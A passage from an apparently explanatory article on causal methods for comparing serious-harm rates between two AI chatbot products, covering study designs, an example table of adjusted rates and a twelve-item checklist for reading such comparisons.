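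Rare harms require large tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2 to 1 per 10,000, each half of the test needs about 235,000 people, which is feasible for a big chatbot but not for a start-up. A developer also can't ethically withhold a safeguard that it already knows works. And testing one feature doesn't show how A ranks against B. To learn that, somebody would have to assign whole products at random. A school district could do this if it planned to buy both and had no reason to prefer either for a particular school.

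Staged rollouts are the next best option. Developers often release a feature in some countries before others, and the countries still waiting show what would have happened without it. Suppose harm falls from 8 to 5 per 100,000 users in the countries that get a new filter and from 7 to 6 in those still waiting. The analyst takes the fall of 1 as the general trend and credits the filter with the other 2. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the filter, which is most believable if the developer chose the order at random.

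A third design uses people who have accounts with both products. Each person is compared with themselves, so lasting traits such as age or a history of depression can't explain the result, even if nobody recorded them. Suppose 1,000 people use A and B equally. Over a year, 30 have a harmful conversation only on B, 12 only on A and 5 on both. People with harm on both or neither don't help distinguish the products, so the comparison uses only the 30 and the 12, and B looks 2.5 times as risky.

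Comparing the same person's conversations on two products fails if people choose a product according to their mood. Someone who uses A for tax questions and B when they can't sleep will have worse conversations on B, even if B is the safer product. Comparing conversations at the same hour would help, but if B's notifications keep people up, the hour is a mediator. Harm can also carry over, for example when a delusion that began on B first appears in a conversation on A. The design suits frequent, brief harms, such as bad medical advice, better than slow ones like dependence.

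All three designs need records that someone planned in advance to keep. Lin and colleagues point out that facts about exposure and failures may be impossible to recover if nobody collected them from the start of a system's use. A developer that wants to prove its product is safer should therefore record assignment, sign-up dates and a few facts about new users from the day of release.

### What to publish

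A reader can judge a comparison only if the analyst publishes the assumptions along with the result. The format below would fit on one page, and its entries continue the invented example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Among adults who start using a chatbot this year, how many more would come to serious harm within six months on B than on A? |
| Reference time | First use of either product |
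| Diagram | Vulnerability → choice of product; vulnerability → harm; product → conversation length → harm |
| Adjusted for, and why | Vulnerability at sign-up: it affects both choice of product and harm, and neither product can have changed it |
| Left out, and why | Conversation length: B's design prolongs conversations |
| How harm was counted | One team graded random samples from both products by the same rules |
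| Known gaps | No data on loneliness; E-value 5.4 |
| Access and funding | Who held the logs, who chose the comparison, who paid |

The diagram and the reasons should be dated before anyone looks at the results, so that nobody can choose the variables that give the answer they prefer. The last row addresses a problem Lin and colleagues describe, which is that the company that runs a product usually has both the best data about it and the most to gain from a good result. Excluding the company would often make a sound comparison impossible, so Lin and colleagues recommend being open about definitions and methods and letting outsiders repeat the analysis where possible.

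The results should appear side by side at three levels of adjustment. The case-mix-adjusted rates below are calculated as if 30% of each product's users were vulnerable, the share for both products combined. The fully adjusted rates also hold conversation length equal.

| Harm per 10,000 users | A | B | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 (3.3–5.0) |
| Case-mix-adjusted | 1.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 (2.4–3.8) |
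| Fully adjusted | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 (1.2–1.9) |

The middle row gives the answer to the stated question. Measured case mix explains the part of the raw difference removed by adjustment, which lowers it from 4.1 to 3. B's developer could still be to blame for that part if it advertised to vulnerable people. Some of the remaining 3 may not be due to B, because the adjustment leaves out loneliness. The intervals account only for chance, so they don't include that uncertainty.

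The fall from 3 to 1.5 is harder to interpret. It suggests that much of B's extra harm is associated with its longer conversations, so B's engineers know where to look. But conversation length can be a collider as well as a mediator, so the fall doesn't measure the share of harm that length causes. B's developer shouldn't present 1.5 as the fair figure, and a critic shouldn't present the whole fall as proof that B harms people by keeping them talking.

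A small gap between ratios can mislead too. If the fully adjusted ratio had also been 3, longer conversations might still matter, because B could lengthen some in ways that help people and others in ways that hurt them. If the raw ratio had been 1 and the case-mix-adjusted ratio 3, B would be a dangerous product that looked no worse in the raw figures because its users were at lower risk.

When a comparison reports ratings instead of rates, the analyst should show which ratings the adjustment changes. *Effect of disability, homelessness, and neighborhood marginalization on risk adjustment* (2024) did this for 23 hospitals. Adjusting for those social factors changed the rating of 5 hospitals on readmission within 30 days and of none on readmission within 7 days. Showing this limits any dispute about the adjustment to the 30-day ratings of those 5 hospitals.

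### A checklist for reading someone else's comparison

1. What decision is the comparison for, and does the reported figure answer it?
2. When does the clock start? Be suspicious of any adjustment variable that the analyst measured after people began using the product.
3. What is the denominator? If it is messages, sessions or active users, check whether one product generates more of them per person.
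4. Whom did the analyst leave out? Look in the methods for minimum usage, outliers, banned accounts and people who quit.
5. Is there a causal reason for each variable? "It improved the model's predictions" isn't one.
6. Did the analyst estimate each variable's effect within products? If the expected rates come from pooled data with no term for the product, the true gap is probably larger than the reported one.
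7. Who counted the harm, and how hard did they look? Two companies' own incident counts aren't comparable unless someone has audited both.
8. Can you see the raw and the case-mix-adjusted rates? If a developer publishes only the most heavily adjusted figure, ask for the others.
9. What important trait of the users is missing, and how strong would it have to be to reverse the result?
10. Could a developer improve its score by turning away people at high risk, or by searching less carefully for incidents?
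11. Do the conclusions go beyond the users, countries, languages and versions in the data? A result for adults writing in English last spring may not hold for teenagers using this month's model.
12. Who controlled the data, and could someone with no stake in the answer repeat the work?
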